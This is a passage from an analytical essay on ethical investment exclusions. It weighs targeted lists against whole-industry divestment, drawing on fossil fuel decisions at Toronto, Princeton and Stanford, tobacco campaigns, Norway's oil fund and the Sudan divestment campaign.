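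Other investors and campaigners also use expansion as a test. Velliv excludes any company that earns revenue from thermal coal and plans to expand in it. *Excluded companies*, a list from the Danish financial group Nykredit, gives "Fossil Expansion" as the reason for many of its entries, and the group reviews each exclusion within two years. *The Fossil Fuel Expansion Index*, from the Australian campaign group Market Forces, names the 200 companies with the biggest plans for new coal, oil and gas. Expansion is closer to conduct than to product, because a company can cancel a new mine and still sell coal from its old one.

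The measure matters to companies as well, since it determines what they must do to get off the list:

| Measure | Example | How a company gets off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Swarthmore's sixteen | Behave better while selling the same fuel |
| Type of fuel | Stanford, 2014 | Stop being mainly a coal miner |
| Reserves | Carbon Underground 200 | Sell or write off reserves |
| Share of revenue | Columbia, Velliv | Shrink the coal business or enlarge the rest |
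| Expansion plans | Market Forces, Nykredit | Cancel new projects |

Some companies get off these lists in ways that do nothing for the climate. A company that sells its mine hands the coal to another owner, who may dig it up faster. An oil company can bring its coal share below 5 per cent by pumping more oil.

### Why start with coal

Princeton University's trustees gave the usual reason for singling out coal and tar sands in 2021: thermal coal emits substantially more carbon dioxide than the fossil fuels that could replace it, and oil from tar sands causes significantly higher emissions than conventional crude, including during extraction (Princeton University, 2021).

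Burning coal releases about 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat, compared with about 73 for crude oil and 56 for natural gas, according to the standard factors governments use in emissions inventories. Gas-fired power stations also convert more of their heat into electricity. A coal plant at 38 per cent efficiency emits about 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while a gas plant at 55 per cent emits about 0.37. Methane leaking from wells and pipelines narrows that gap, sometimes by a lot.

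Coal is also easier to replace. Most thermal coal goes to power stations, and wind, sunlight and gas can also generate electricity, whereas airlines have few alternatives to kerosene. The University of Toronto's *Report of the President's Advisory Committee on Divestment from Fossil Fuels* (Karney, Burns and colleagues, 2015) cited research finding that over 80 per cent of coal reserves, half of gas reserves and a third of oil reserves must stay in the ground until 2050 to limit warming to 2 degrees.

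That makes a good case for selling coal before oil, but a weaker one for selling coal and keeping oil, because oil and gas together still cause more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Coal is also harder to replace in some countries than in others. Karney and colleagues quoted a former Indian environment minister who expected coal to supply half of India's power in 25 years even with the most aggressive programmes for nuclear, hydro, solar and wind. Their test for coal-burning power companies applied only to Canadian and American ones.

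Coal companies don't seem much more likely than oil and gas companies to exceed production limits consistent with the climate goal. One study, according to an abstract reprinted on the campaign site True Sustainability School, gave each of the 142 largest producers of coal, oil and gas a production budget consistent with 1.5 degrees of warming. Between 2014 and 2020, under the middle scenario, 64 per cent of the coal companies, 63 per cent of the oil companies and 70 per cent of the gas companies exceeded their budgets. An investor who divested from companies for exceeding their budgets would keep about a third of the coal companies and sell about two-thirds of the oil and gas companies.

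A less flattering explanation for why institutions start with coal is that they own very little of it. In 2022 Princeton had about $1.7 billion exposed to fossil fuels, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Only about $19 million of that was in companies that got more than 15 per cent of their revenue from thermal coal, and none was in companies that got as much from tar sands. At that threshold, a coal and tar sands rule would have affected about 1 per cent of the university's fossil fuel holdings. The argument about emissions may still be right, but adopting a coal rule that requires selling so little is poor evidence of how strongly an institution believes in it.

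### The Toronto Principle

The Toronto committee made the fullest argument for divesting from more than coal but less than the whole fossil fuel industry. In March 2014 a student group, Toronto350, petitioned the university to sell all its direct investments in fossil fuel companies within five years. The president, Meric Gertler, appointed a committee of ten led by Bryan Karney, an engineering professor. It reported in December 2015, days after governments meeting in Paris had agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

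The committee accepted that every fossil fuel company does some social injury. But it called blanket divestment "unprincipled and inappropriate" because divesting from a company declares that the university wants the company's behaviour eliminated, not just reduced. The committee thought that was justified for apartheid and tobacco, which have no redeeming use, but not for fossil fuels, because hospitals need diesel generators when the power goes out and poor countries need cheap energy. It concluded that a university should not invest in activities that cause social injury unless they bring society indispensable benefits that it cannot reasonably get in another way. Its members later called this the Toronto Principle.

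To separate necessary fuel from unnecessary fuel, the committee used the climate limit. It put the world's remaining carbon budget at 1,000 gigatonnes up to 2050, which leaves room for some coal, oil and gas but for much less than companies already hold in proven reserves. A company should therefore go if its actions "blatantly disregard" the effort to stop at 1.5 degrees. The committee suggested three signs of this:

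- The company gets more than 10 per cent of its revenue from unconventional or aggressive extraction, such as tar sands mining or Arctic drilling.
- It knowingly spreads disinformation about climate science, or distorts science or policy to delay regulation.
- It gets more than 10 per cent of its revenue from mining coal for power or, if it is a Canadian or American power company, from coal-fired plants.

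The committee named seven companies that appeared to qualify. Five were coal miners, including Peabody Energy and Arch Coal. The others were ConocoPhillips, for its Arctic plans, and Exxon Mobil, for its alleged funding of disinformation. The university was to repeat the assessment every year and publish the results. A company that was steadily cutting back its aggressive extraction might be exempted.

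The committee also argued that targeting would protect the university's credibility, since an institution that heats its buildings with gas looks hypocritical when it condemns everyone who sells gas. Targeting would leave the university free to work with the companies it had not condemned.

The principle is clear, but the committee did not apply it consistently. If the university wants to eliminate Arctic drilling, a company that gets 9 per cent of its revenue from it should be excluded too. The word "indispensable" raises a larger difficulty. A hospital needs diesel, but not from any particular company, and the same refinery supplies ambulances and speedboats. Total production breaks the carbon budget, and conventional wells contribute to that total. The committee answered that some reserves, such as those in the Arctic, have no place in any acceptable total. That justifies excluding the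 companies that drill there, but it doesn't show that the remaining companies produce only what the world needs. Campaigners for excluding the whole industry have focused on this gap.

In March 2016 Gertler declined to adopt the targeted list. In *Beyond Divestment* (Gertler, 2016), he instead told the university's investment managers to weigh environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in all direct investments, as risks to long-term returns. He argued that the university owed a legal duty to the beneficiaries of its pension and endowment funds, and that inventing definitions no other investor used would be costly when outside firms already sold ESG assessments. He also noted that fossil fuel companies accounted for only a quarter of Canada's greenhouse gas emissions, so a policy aimed at them would miss transport, buildings and factories. He thought engagement might help too, although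 with about $6.5 billion under management the university would have to join other investors to influence companies.

Gertler's argument based on the one-quarter figure is misleading because the figure includes emissions from producing fuel but leaves out those from burning it, which are assigned to the people who drive cars and heat houses. Much of what he attributed to transport came from petrol and diesel that the oil companies had sold. His legal argument was stronger, though the committee had also argued that the companies on its list were bad long-term investments.

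Gertler expected that a proper ESG assessment would find the listed companies undesirable anyway, and he reported that the university held no direct investments in any of the seven. The committee's recommendation would therefore not have required the university to sell any holdings in those companies at first, and the two sides were arguing mainly about what the university should say.

Nine of the ten committee members replied in the student newspaper The Varsity in April. They welcomed the ESG policy and conceded that it might amount to divestment in practice, but they thought it rested on the wrong reason. Protecting the university's returns is a condition any divestment must meet, they wrote, but the reason to divest is that taking part in serious social injury is wrong. They asked what the president would do if analysts found that the worst companies were no riskier than the rest. The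 Toronto Principle would still give the university a reason to sell those companies, but an ESG policy would not.

Five years later, in October 2021, Gertler went well beyond the committee's proposal and announced that the university would sell all its direct investments in fossil fuel companies within a year, and those it held through pooled funds by 2030 at the latest. Toronto therefore excluded the whole industry without ever adopting the targeted list. The committee may still have helped by making divestment respectable on campus, but the students had asked for full divestment from the start.

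### Princeton's ninety companies

Princeton adopted both kinds of exclusion on the same day in May 2021. A campaign group, Divest Princeton, had petitioned in February 2020 for the university to sell all its fossil fuel holdings and refuse new research money from the industry. The trustees made a narrower commitment to "dissociate" from companies in thermal coal and tar sands, unless a company could prove that it met a rigorous emissions standard, and from companies engaged in climate disinformation. Dissociation at Princeton means avoiding gifts, grants, purchases and paid partnerships as well as shares.

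On 29 September 2022 Princeton named 90 companies, all in coal or tar sands. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton to dissociate from 90 fossil fuel companies, including Exxon Mobil* (2022) reported that the university had current or recent financial ties with ten of them. The university wrote to the companies' leaders, and a company could get off the list by correcting the facts or showing that it had changed. The Nation's *Princeton Activists Just Won a Historic Victory for Climate Research* (2022), by students who supported the campaign, says companies had 90 days to do so and calls this a loophole. The Sudan laws also gave companies 90 days, which served to catch mistakes.

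Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Divestment Gets Its Power From the People* reports that Exxon Mobil was on the university's list but BP was not, because BP did not meet the criteria. Both companies had given the university research money. Shell was also missing from the list, which Divest Princeton called regrettable. A rule based on coal and tar sands will produce odd results like these because it takes no account of how much other oil and gas a company sells.

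The distinction made little difference to Princeton University's endowment at first. The same announcement, *Princeton dissociates from segments of fossil fuel industry*, said that the university's investment company, Princo, would sell all its holdings in publicly traded fossil fuel companies, with the stated aim of moving towards an endowment with net-zero emissions. The university did not declare that the oil industry as a whole conflicted with its values. It would sell its BP shares because of the endowment's carbon footprint, but it could still accept research grants from BP.

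### Judging whether a company misled the public

Princeton's trustees named no company for disinformation, although it had been one of their two grounds for dissociation in 2021. A faculty panel had worked out a test for it. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Faculty report recommends criteria for Princeton to evaluate companies for fossil fuel*, the panel sorted misleading statements into five groups: that the climate isn't changing, that human emissions aren't the cause, that the effects aren't bad, that climate policies and solutions don't work, and that climate science is unreliable.

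The panel said that before condemning a company for making such a claim, the university must find it more likely than not that the company intended to mislead, which is the standard of proof in civil cases. A scorecard listed the evidence to examine, including advertisements, social media, membership of organisations that spread disinformation, and differences between a company's private and public statements. The panel advised starting with the worst cases.

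The test should work well on a company that denied warming in its advertisements while its own scientists predicted it. It works less well on a company that claims a climate policy doesn't work, since some policies don't, and an economist with no ties to the industry might say the same. The panel knew this and left room for legitimate scepticism, but a university using the scorecard would still have to judge what a company's executives believed.

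The trustees decided that the bar for dissociation on this ground was "exceedingly high", especially because there were no quantitative standards and the university was committed to open debate. They left open the possibility of naming companies later. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that panel member Michael Oppenheimer thought the trustees had left something important undone, while the panel's chair, Anu Ramaswami, agreed with their decision.

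Stanford faced the same problem when students asked its new school of sustainability to stop taking money from fossil fuel companies. Brest and colleagues considered two conduct tests and liked neither. One would have cut ties with companies that lacked a credible plan to align their emissions with the Paris agreement. The committee thought that applying this test would force the university to take official positions on policy questions, such as whether a company may count carbon offsets or meet its target by selling its oil fields. Stanford's rules on academic freedom forbid such positions. Such a test is possible, though. An annex to Leiden University's *Procedure for fossil fuel collaboration* lists companies that the Dutch university has assessed for Paris alignment, for use in decisions about research ties.

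The other test concerned companies that had obstructed climate policy. The committee saw more promise in the narrower charge of disinformation, because deliberate deception conflicts with a university's purpose whatever one thinks about energy policy. It wondered whether it could rely on court rulings, since several American cities and states were suing oil companies over misleading advertising. But the laws differ from place to place and many of the cases were unfinished. Michael Burger, who runs a centre on climate law at Columbia, doubted that anyone could build a reliable screen from them soon. Campaigners replied in True Sustainability School's *Committee released an uninspired report but this isn't the end* that most of the school's oil company funders had fuelled disinformation, lobbying against climate policy and greenwashing.

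The committee proposed that law students examine the question, and in spring 2025 a group at Stanford did so. In *Dissociation from Companies Engaged in Misleading Communications*, Abraham, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) considered when, if ever, a Stanford research programme should break with a fossil fuel producer because of its behaviour. They used the term "misleading communications" in their report, although their course had "disinformation" in its title. The difference could matter a good deal, because a company can mislead people without meaning to. A test of whether its statements were misleading would avoid the need to prove intent, which is the hardest part, but it would also put careless companies on the same list as dishonest ones.

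A university that relied on courts would not have to judge intent itself, but courts rule only on companies that someone sues, often many years after the statements were made. Princeton's criteria concern what companies are doing now and are likely to do, so a judgment about advertisements from the 1990s would not be enough to exclude a company there. By contrast, anyone can look up a company's coal revenue each year. That probably explains why both universities acted on coal and neither acted on deception, even though deception is the more obvious wrong for a university to object to.

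### Which exclusions grew and which lapsed

Campaigners often accept a coal rule in the hope that it will lead to a wider one. Columbia adopted a policy against direct investments in listed oil and gas companies in 2021, four years after its coal decision, though the first decision may not have led to the second. Stanford's trustees tightened their standard in 2018, reserving divestment for conduct so "abhorrent and ethically unjustifiable" as to resemble apartheid or genocide. In 2020 they refused to extend their coal decision to oil and gas, despite the precedent of the earlier sale.

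Princeton's list grew longer but still included companies only for coal or tar sands. According to Brest and colleagues, it covered 2,371 companies by mid-2024, only 29 of which had any current or recent financial relationship with the university. Tomlinson and Bonette (2026), in *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment*, put the number at more than 1,700 in January 2026, so either the list had shrunk or the two counts include different things.

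Meanwhile, Princeton had relaxed its restrictions on listed companies, allowing them from October 2024 to pay for research with environmental benefits. The university said the ban on their funding had had an "unfair impact across our faculty" (Brinded, *Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies*, 2024). Sankaran Sundaresan, an engineer who had worked with Exxon Mobil for over 30 years, told The Daily Princetonian that the ban had set back several of his projects (*Energy researchers report surprise, enthusiasm at reinstated fossil fuel funding*, 2024). Others argued that contact with researchers changed the companies. Lynn Loo, a former director of the university's energy centre, said Exxon Mobil employees had told her that talks with Princeton researchers had put net zero on their agenda. This is second-hand evidence from people who benefit from the partnership,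 but it describes the sort of influence that engagement is supposed to have.

The university also stopped publishing the names of the companies that met its criteria, according to *With their dirty deal, Princeton has chosen the fossil fuel industry*, a column by two students in The Daily Princetonian. An unpublished list can still keep the university's money out of those companies. But it cannot embarrass them or inform other investors, and those were the main effects a sale of this size could be expected to have.

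The wider exclusion lasted less than four years. Princo finished selling its shares in listed fossil fuel companies within about a year of the 2022 announcement. Its president at the time, Andrew Golden, said in 2023 that if the university considered divestment a moral obligation, it should accept the cost, because "our principles should not be for sale". His successor, Vincent Tuohey, ended the policy on 1 June 2026, announcing in Princo's *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* (2026) that it would no longer exclude all publicly traded oil and gas companies. Princo still excludes thermal coal and tar sands. Tuohey also set 2046 as the date for a net-zero endowment.

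He gave three main reasons. First, it was not obvious that selling the shares had brought the endowment meaningfully closer to net zero. Second, large energy companies would play a significant part in the shift to clean energy, and might belong in a net-zero endowment. Third, Princo needed flexibility at a time of financial strain, because Princeton depends on its endowment more than any other major research university does. Earlier in the year the university had lowered its expected long-term return from 10.2 to 8 per cent, according to Hersh (2026) in *University Revises Net-Zero Endowment Strategy Amid Broader Financial Prudence*, and had since cut benefits and laid off staff.

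The first reason is hard to assess, since Tuohey had only just set up the committee that would measure the endowment's emissions. The second is a forecast, and former campaigners told Tomlinson and Bonette that they had not yet seen oil companies lead on clean energy. On the third, Tuohey gave no estimate of what the exclusion had cost. He also quoted the university's president, Christopher Eisgruber, who wrote in 2022 that divestment takes no carbon out of the air because somebody else buys the shares. That argument applies equally to coal companies, which Princeton still refuses to hold.

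The university had adopted the surviving exclusion, on coal and tar sands, through a different process from the wider sale. The trustees approved it after a university committee found sustained concern on campus, a serious conflict with a central university value, and enough agreement to act. Tuohey described the wider sale as a voluntary step by Princo, unconnected to that process. Princeton Alumni Weekly had reported in 2022 that the trustees voted for both, but the university's own announcement attributed only the exclusion of the 90 companies to their vote and presented the wider sale as Princo's action. The case for selling oil and gas rested on the endowment's carbon footprint, so a new investment chief who doubted that selling worked could drop the policy without having to argue that the oil business was acceptable.

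## The case for excluding a whole industry

Campaigners for excluding a whole industry claim that the business itself is wrong, which Princeton never declared about selling oil. That claim is easiest to defend for tobacco.

### The argument from the product

The argument runs in four steps:

1. The product does serious harm when customers use it normally.
2. The best-run company in the industry still causes that harm, because it sells the same product.
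3. Anyone who funds such a company contributes to the harm.
4. So good conduct in other respects does not excuse holding the company.

Cigarettes clearly satisfy the first step. According to the *FAQs* of Tobacco Free Portfolios, a group that asks investors to stop investing in tobacco, no level of smoking is safe, and smoking contributes to the early death of two in three smokers, or about eight million deaths a year.

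*Business Model Red Flags* (2026), by Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, describes products whose harm is inseparable from their intended function, including tobacco and cluster munitions. Companies usually reduce the harm from a product through better labels, responsible marketing or checks on who buys it. Shift thinks none of these can deal with a product that harms people when it works as designed. A cigarette maker can pay its farmers well and run its factories on solar power, but its cigarettes will still cause cancer.

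This is also why anti-tobacco campaigners see no point in engaging with tobacco companies. They would accept nothing less than the companies giving up their main business, and Tobacco Free Portfolios considers it futile to ask for that.

The third step is weaker. Kemp and colleagues describe the campaigners' principle as a duty not to support, or benefit from, products that cause significant social harm. But supporting a company is different from benefiting from it. Someone who buys a tobacco share from another investor gives the company very little support, while a bank that lends it money gives much more. The shareholder does clearly benefit. Wander and Malone (2007) recount in *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* that campaigners in the 1990s asked whether it was ethical to pay for public spending with profits from a product that causes addiction and disease. Norway's Graver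 Committee thought that benefiting from a wrong does not by itself make anyone complicit. But one can still object to a state health service being funded partly by cigarette dividends, even if the dividends would otherwise go to somebody else.

However, an investor who has already decided to sell the worst companies can't use doubts about the third step as a reason to keep the rest. If a share in a careful cigarette maker contributes nothing to the harm, the same is true of a share in a careless one.

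The fourth step also requires that even an honest company in the industry does enough harm to justify selling its shares. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, an accomplice's blame grows with the badness of the wrong and the size of the contribution, so a cigarette maker that also bribes officials is a worse holding than an honest one, but both can be bad enough to sell. This is easy to accept for tobacco. If deaths follow market share, a company with a tenth of the market accounts for roughly 800,000 deaths a year, and no improvement in its factories could make up for that. Eating chocolate does far less damage, so child labour on the cocoa farms may well matter more than the product, and it makes sense to rank chocolate companies by their conduct.

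### Products that people still need

Fossil fuels fit the first two steps almost as well as tobacco does. People buy coal and oil to burn them, and fuel from a company with an excellent safety record warms the planet as much as the same fuel from a careless one. Kemp and colleagues quote the American climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who complained that universities were subsidising education with investments that guaranteed their students "won't have much of a planet" to use it on.

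The usual objection to excluding the whole fossil fuel industry is that people still need the fuel. In *Fossil fuel divestment efforts could hinder energy transition efforts more than they help*, UBS argues that fossil fuels are not the new cigarettes and that divestment is a blunt instrument and generally a last resort. *Impact of higher-income countries on child health in lower-income countries from a climate change perspective* is far less favorable to the oil industry but makes a similar distinction. It describes the earlier campaigns against apartheid and tobacco advertising as less complex, because the entire world economy relies on fossil fuels. If oil suddenly disappeared, food would stop reaching cities, whereas smokers would live longer without cigarettes after a brief withdrawal.

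Even anti-tobacco campaigners don't claim that their argument extends to other industries. Tobacco Free Portfolios tells investors that exclusion is for exceptional cases, and that engagement or best-in-class investing may suit other industries. The Tobacco-Free Finance Pledge, published by the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI), calls tobacco "distinct from any other" industry. The campaigners have a tactical reason to say this, since fund managers who fear demands to exclude other industries want to hear that tobacco is a special case. Still, an investor who wants to exclude oil needs more than the comparison with tobacco.

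Supporters of exclusion can reply that they can condemn a business without demanding that it stop tomorrow. They can want oil production to shrink over thirty years and refuse to profit from it in the meantime, while other investors keep hospitals supplied with diesel. This reply is a little awkward because it relies on others to do what the investor calls wrong. If every investor followed the rule at once, either the diesel would run out or governments would have to pay for it, though some campaigners would be happy for governments to do so. The fossil fuel case is therefore much more persuasive as a demand for planned decline than as a claim that nobody should sell oil today.

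Views about which products people need also change. Norway's 2026 committee wants the oil fund to readmit some makers of nuclear weapons because the weapons are valuable to NATO as a deterrent, as Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*. The weapons are as destructive as before, but the committee's view of Norway's security has changed. Shift points out that products can also become less acceptable, as tobacco did when evidence of its harm accumulated. It accepts that investors will disagree about which products are inherently harmful, so the first step of the argument is open to dispute for almost any product less deadly than cigarettes.

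### Approval by omission

Someone who isn't convinced by the argument from the product may still prefer a whole-industry rule, because selling only the worst companies can make it look as if the investor approves of the others. Suppose an investor drops three cigarette makers for using child labour and keeps six. The investor may not mean to endorse the six, but those companies can now say that a demanding ethical investor examined them and kept its shares.

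Tobacco Free Portfolios explains that many agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance compare each company only with others in its sector, and give at least one company in each sector top marks. At these agencies, some tobacco company therefore gets an A, however harmful its cigarettes are.

Tobacco companies have wanted to look responsible. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress in reducing commercially driven health harms* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. Companies promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. California Healthline reports on a 2006 study by Wander and Malone, which found that Philip Morris first refused to put labels on cigarettes it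 sold abroad, then did so voluntarily and gained political and public advantage. The labels did not deter smoking, and in some countries many smokers found them confusing or could not read them.

*Association between tobacco company corporate social responsibility claims, support for the company* (Borges, Turci and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about public opinion. In this experiment, 4,047 Brazilian adults watched one of two three-minute videos about an invented cigarette maker, Cruzeiro do Sul. Both videos described the company's business, and one also described its support for family farms, green practices and racial inclusion. People who saw that version rated the company 0.16 points more favourably on a five-point scale. They were also 14 per cent more likely to rate its cigarettes as no more harmful than other brands, although none of the activities described made the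 cigarettes safer. The added claims didn't change people's support for tobacco control policies or their intention to smoke.

These findings show that a cigarette maker gains from a good reputation, but not that being left off an exclusion list gives it one, since in every case except the ratings the message came from the company itself. The result on policy also counts against the certification argument, because campaigners' main worry about approval is its effect on regulation.

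An investor that divests from only the worst companies in an industry may seem to endorse the ones it keeps. It can reduce this risk by stating publicly that leaving a company off the exclusion list isn't an endorsement. Excluding a whole industry doesn't remove the risk entirely either, because a fund that drops tobacco and keeps alcohol may seem to approve of alcohol. But the problem is probably worse within an industry, where a company can compare itself with a named rival that sells the same thing.

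### The cost of judging conduct

A rule based on the product also takes less work to apply. The best evidence comes from Norway's fund, which for years used both kinds of rule at the same time. It had to exclude every maker of tobacco and certain weapons, but it could choose whether to exclude a company for misconduct. In its review, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the fund's ethics council explains that one reason for the difference was that nobody could realistically identify and assess every company that might have misbehaved.

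From 2015 to 2025 the council assessed more than 1,000 cases and contacted about 60 companies a year. It hired consultants to investigate conditions in factories and on plantations, and it sent a draft of its reasoning to every company that faced exclusion or observation for its conduct. This work led to 88 exclusions, some of them for what the companies produced. Corruption cases took a lot of work and led to few exclusions. Product-based exclusions followed "almost automatically" from the political decision to have the rule.

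The climate rules provide similar evidence. Tveitdal reports that the fund has excluded more than 70 companies under its coal rule, which has numerical thresholds, but only four, all Canadian, for unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, under a conduct rule with no set threshold. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the coal rule had already removed many of the heaviest emitters. It also supports measurable rules in general rather than whole-industry exclusion, since the coal rule lets some companies with modest coal businesses stay. A targeted rule can be clear too. *On Divestment, Adopt the Toronto Principle* (Franta, 2016) recommended Toronto's targeted rule to Harvard as a "clear line", while conceding that it might not go far enough.

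Companies can manipulate a conduct test more easily than a product test, because they can quickly write a good policy without following it but can hardly hide that they make cigarettes. Norway's ethics council found that companies did not always put their own policies against abuses into practice, so it had to ask for details of how they handled risks and whistleblowers' reports.

Product rules also have unclear boundaries. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and the council decided that excluding every company that makes such a component would be very difficult in practice. In 2017 it hired a weapons expert to help decide which companies to exclude. Whether the rule covered submarines built to carry the weapons was disputed until a 2021 revision of the guidelines included them. Tobacco raised no such difficulty, and the council's main task was to find all the producers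 in an enormous portfolio.

A blanket rule achieves these savings by ignoring differences in how companies behave, which are what the investor cares about when conduct is the main problem. A rule against all clothing companies would cost almost nothing to apply and would remove every sweatshop from the portfolio, but it would also remove every decent factory. The savings are a good reason for a broad rule only if the product itself does most of the harm, because the rule then makes few serious mistakes. Otherwise, the investor should pay for research into each company or accept that some bad companies will slip through.

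### Stigma and reinstatement

Campaigners also think it is easier to stigmatise a whole industry than the companies that rank worst within it. Most people find it easier to remember that cigarettes kill than to remember how a particular company ranked. The Tobacco-Free Finance Pledge aims to "de-normalise" financial links with the whole industry. Don't Bank on the Bomb, the campaign against financing nuclear weapons, warned in 2018 that institutions that kept supporting weapons producers would become "increasingly isolated and stigmatised", according to Kemp and colleagues.

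The evidence that stigma matters is reasonable, though none of it compares targeted lists with industry-wide ones. Kemp and colleagues note that investor campaigns on landmines and cluster munitions were closely tied to the wider campaigns that produced treaties banning both. They also cite Bergman's study of the fossil fuel movement, which found small direct effects but significant indirect ones, such as changes in public debate. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris's most senior managers seriously considered leaving tobacco, and their discussions centred on how the anti-smoking movement had changed public attitudes. The company stayed in the business, however, and investors were only one of many groups pressing it.

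The stigma a campaign attaches to a single notorious company depends on a scandal and can fade when the company apologises or changes its name. An apology or a new name doesn't make a product such as cigarettes safe, so campaigners who want a law against a product have some reason to target the whole industry.

Excluding a whole industry may leave its companies with no reason to improve. If cigarette makers stay on the exclusion list whatever they do, investors offer them no reward for ending child labour. In principle, a company can get off the list by leaving the business. Norway's fund readmitted 20 companies between 2015 and 2025, after annual reviews found that the grounds for excluding them no longer applied. Leaving is realistic for a conglomerate with one small weapons factory, but a company that makes only cigarettes would in effect have to close.

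Anti-tobacco campaigners accept this because they don't think a better cigarette company is worth having. The objection is stronger for fossil fuels. An oil company that stops leaking methane does good even if it keeps selling oil, and investors who exclude it regardless give up whatever influence they have over it. How much influence they lose depends on how far they can change a company's cost of capital.

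### Fairness to the few and to the reformer

Companies on a short list often complain that they are being singled out for what their whole industry does. The complaint has some merit when all the companies sell the same harmful product. An oil company on a list of seven can point to dozens of others whose fuel does the same damage, and can reasonably suspect that campaigners chose it because it was famous.

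Whether a short list is unfair to the companies on it depends on how the investor chose them. A traffic officer who can stop only one speeding driver can fairly stop the fastest, but not the one with the most expensive car. Similarly, a short list is fair if the listed companies are worse by a measure that matters and the investor applies that measure to every company in the industry. Students writing in The Nation complained that Princeton had set aside a test of climate disinformation as "too complicated". If the test was too complicated to apply to every company, using it on only two or three well-known ones would have been unfair to them.

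A whole-industry rule is unfair in a different way, because it excludes a company that reforms along with the rest. Among the pesticide makers, Dogwood treats its waste and has set a date to stop making the poison, yet investors sell its shares along with those of Alder, which dumps its waste and ignores its investors. The standard defence is that nobody is entitled to anyone else's investment. The Graver Committee also saw exclusion as a way for the fund to avoid complicity rather than to punish companies. If so, Dogwood has lost a shareholder but has not been treated unjustly.

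That defence is hard to reconcile with the argument from stigma. If exclusion is a private decision not to take part, the reformer has little to complain about, but the decision also does little to mark the industry as unacceptable. If it does brand every company in the industry as disreputable, it blames Dogwood, which deserves less blame, along with Alder. Campaigners who rely on stigma therefore owe the reformer a remedy. The simplest is to exclude both companies but publish the reasons, so that the public can see that Dogwood is on the list only for its product and will come off it on a known date.

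### Three hard cases

A coal company closing its mines on schedule is the best case for an exception. The first two steps apply to it today, since the coal it sells this year does as much damage as any other company's, so a strict whole-industry rule excludes it. But the harm has an end date, and shareholders can help hold the company to it. If ethical investors all sell, the remaining owners may vote to keep the mines open. The researchers on child health also worry that smaller companies less open to public scrutiny may replace those that cut back. The schedule should be binding, and the company should close the mines rather than sell them.

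Some tobacco companies sell e-cigarettes or heated tobacco alongside cigarettes and say they want smokers to switch. If smokers do, some of them will live longer. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) examined nine leading listed tobacco companies from 2008 to 2023 and found that revenue from the newer products remained small, although cigarette sales had fallen steadily. One of the nine may have moved much further than the others, and a blanket rule would ignore that difference. Even so, a company that still sells cigarettes still causes the harm that justified the exclusion, and the newer products don't cancel it. The company would have a stronger case for an exemption if it set a date for its last cigarette, as the coal company has done for its last mine. Investors would then have to judge the newer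 products separately, and the less harm those products did, the weaker the case for excluding the company would be.

An oil company might spend $1 billion a year on wind farms and $9 billion on new wells. A ranking that credits green spending could place it above a rival that builds no wind farms and drills no new wells, even though the rival adds less oil to the world's supply. Excluding the whole industry avoids that mistake because it excludes both companies. A targeted rule that excludes any company expanding its production also avoids it, and keeps the rival. The example is therefore a better argument for choosing the right measure than for excluding every company. Investors who want to invest in wind farms can usually buy shares in a company that builds only those.

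## What the Sudan campaign changed in companies and in Sudan

The Sudan campaigners expected targeted divestment to work in stages. Investors would sell their shares in the worst companies, the share prices would fall, the companies would leave Sudan or change their conduct, and the government would then stop the killing in Darfur. Any stage could succeed without leading to the next, and the evidence of success is weaker for each later stage.

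### How much investors sold

The fullest count of divestment is in *Sudan Divestment* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Fund managers in 23 states reported that between 2006 and January 2010 they had sold or frozen (kept but stopped adding to) almost $3.5 billion of investments in 67 companies. Some of the state laws behind these sales also covered Iran or other countries.

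New Jersey sold nearly $2.2 billion, 62 per cent of the total, and made its last sale in May 2006, two months after the Task Force published its case for a short list. Desai classes New Jersey among the states that wrote their own rules instead of adopting the Task Force's model law. Oregon, the second-largest seller, also wrote its own rules, as did Connecticut, Maine and Maryland. These five states account for about three-quarters of the total, so most of the recorded sales can't be credited to the model law. Their rules weren't necessarily broad, since Oregon started with only four companies.

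The campaign influenced fund managers mainly by persuading state legislators, who then required the managers to act. Of the 29 managers who had sold or frozen investments, or planned to, 19 said that a state law or policy required it. Only seven of those 19 said that concern about supporting genocide or terrorism had been a major or moderate reason.

Private investors sold too. American holdings in six foreign companies with oil operations in Sudan fell from $14.4 billion in March 2007 to $5.9 billion in December 2009, although the share prices rose about 7 per cent over the same period. Most of the drop came between March and September 2008, during the global financial crisis, when investors were selling many kinds of foreign shares. GAO could not find quarterly figures for a proper comparison group, but its rough comparison for 2008 found that American holdings fell 59 per cent in the Sudan-linked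 companies, 40 per cent in all foreign oil and gas companies, and 46 per cent in foreign shares generally. The difference suggests Sudan mattered to some sellers, but most of the investment firms GAO contacted said they had traded for normal business reasons.

### Whether share prices fell

*When Does a Stock Boycott Work?* (Ding, Parwada and colleagues, 2018) is the study that comes closest to isolating the campaign's effect. It examines a large sample of institutional investors' trades from 2001 to 2012 in four emerging-market stocks that the campaign targeted. More intense campaigning was associated with stocks being less widely held and with more depressed prices. Investors from countries more sympathetic to corporate social responsibility responded more strongly.

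The last finding makes the result more believable, because investors worried only about profits should have sold wherever they lived. But four stocks are a small sample. Campaigners were also likely to be most active when the news from Darfur was worst, and the same news could have lowered prices by making sanctions or attacks on oil workers seem more likely. Ownership breadth also may not reflect how much large investors buy or sell. In GAO's data, the number of American investors holding shares in the six companies fell by only a tenth, while the value of their holdings fell by nearly 60 per cent.

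In 2008 the Genocide Intervention Network, which was part of the campaign, worked with Bloomberg to study the returns of 37 companies linked to Sudan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan divestment campaigns gain momentum*. The worst offenders' returns trailed the average of their peers by 46 percentage points over one year, 22 over three years and 7 over five.

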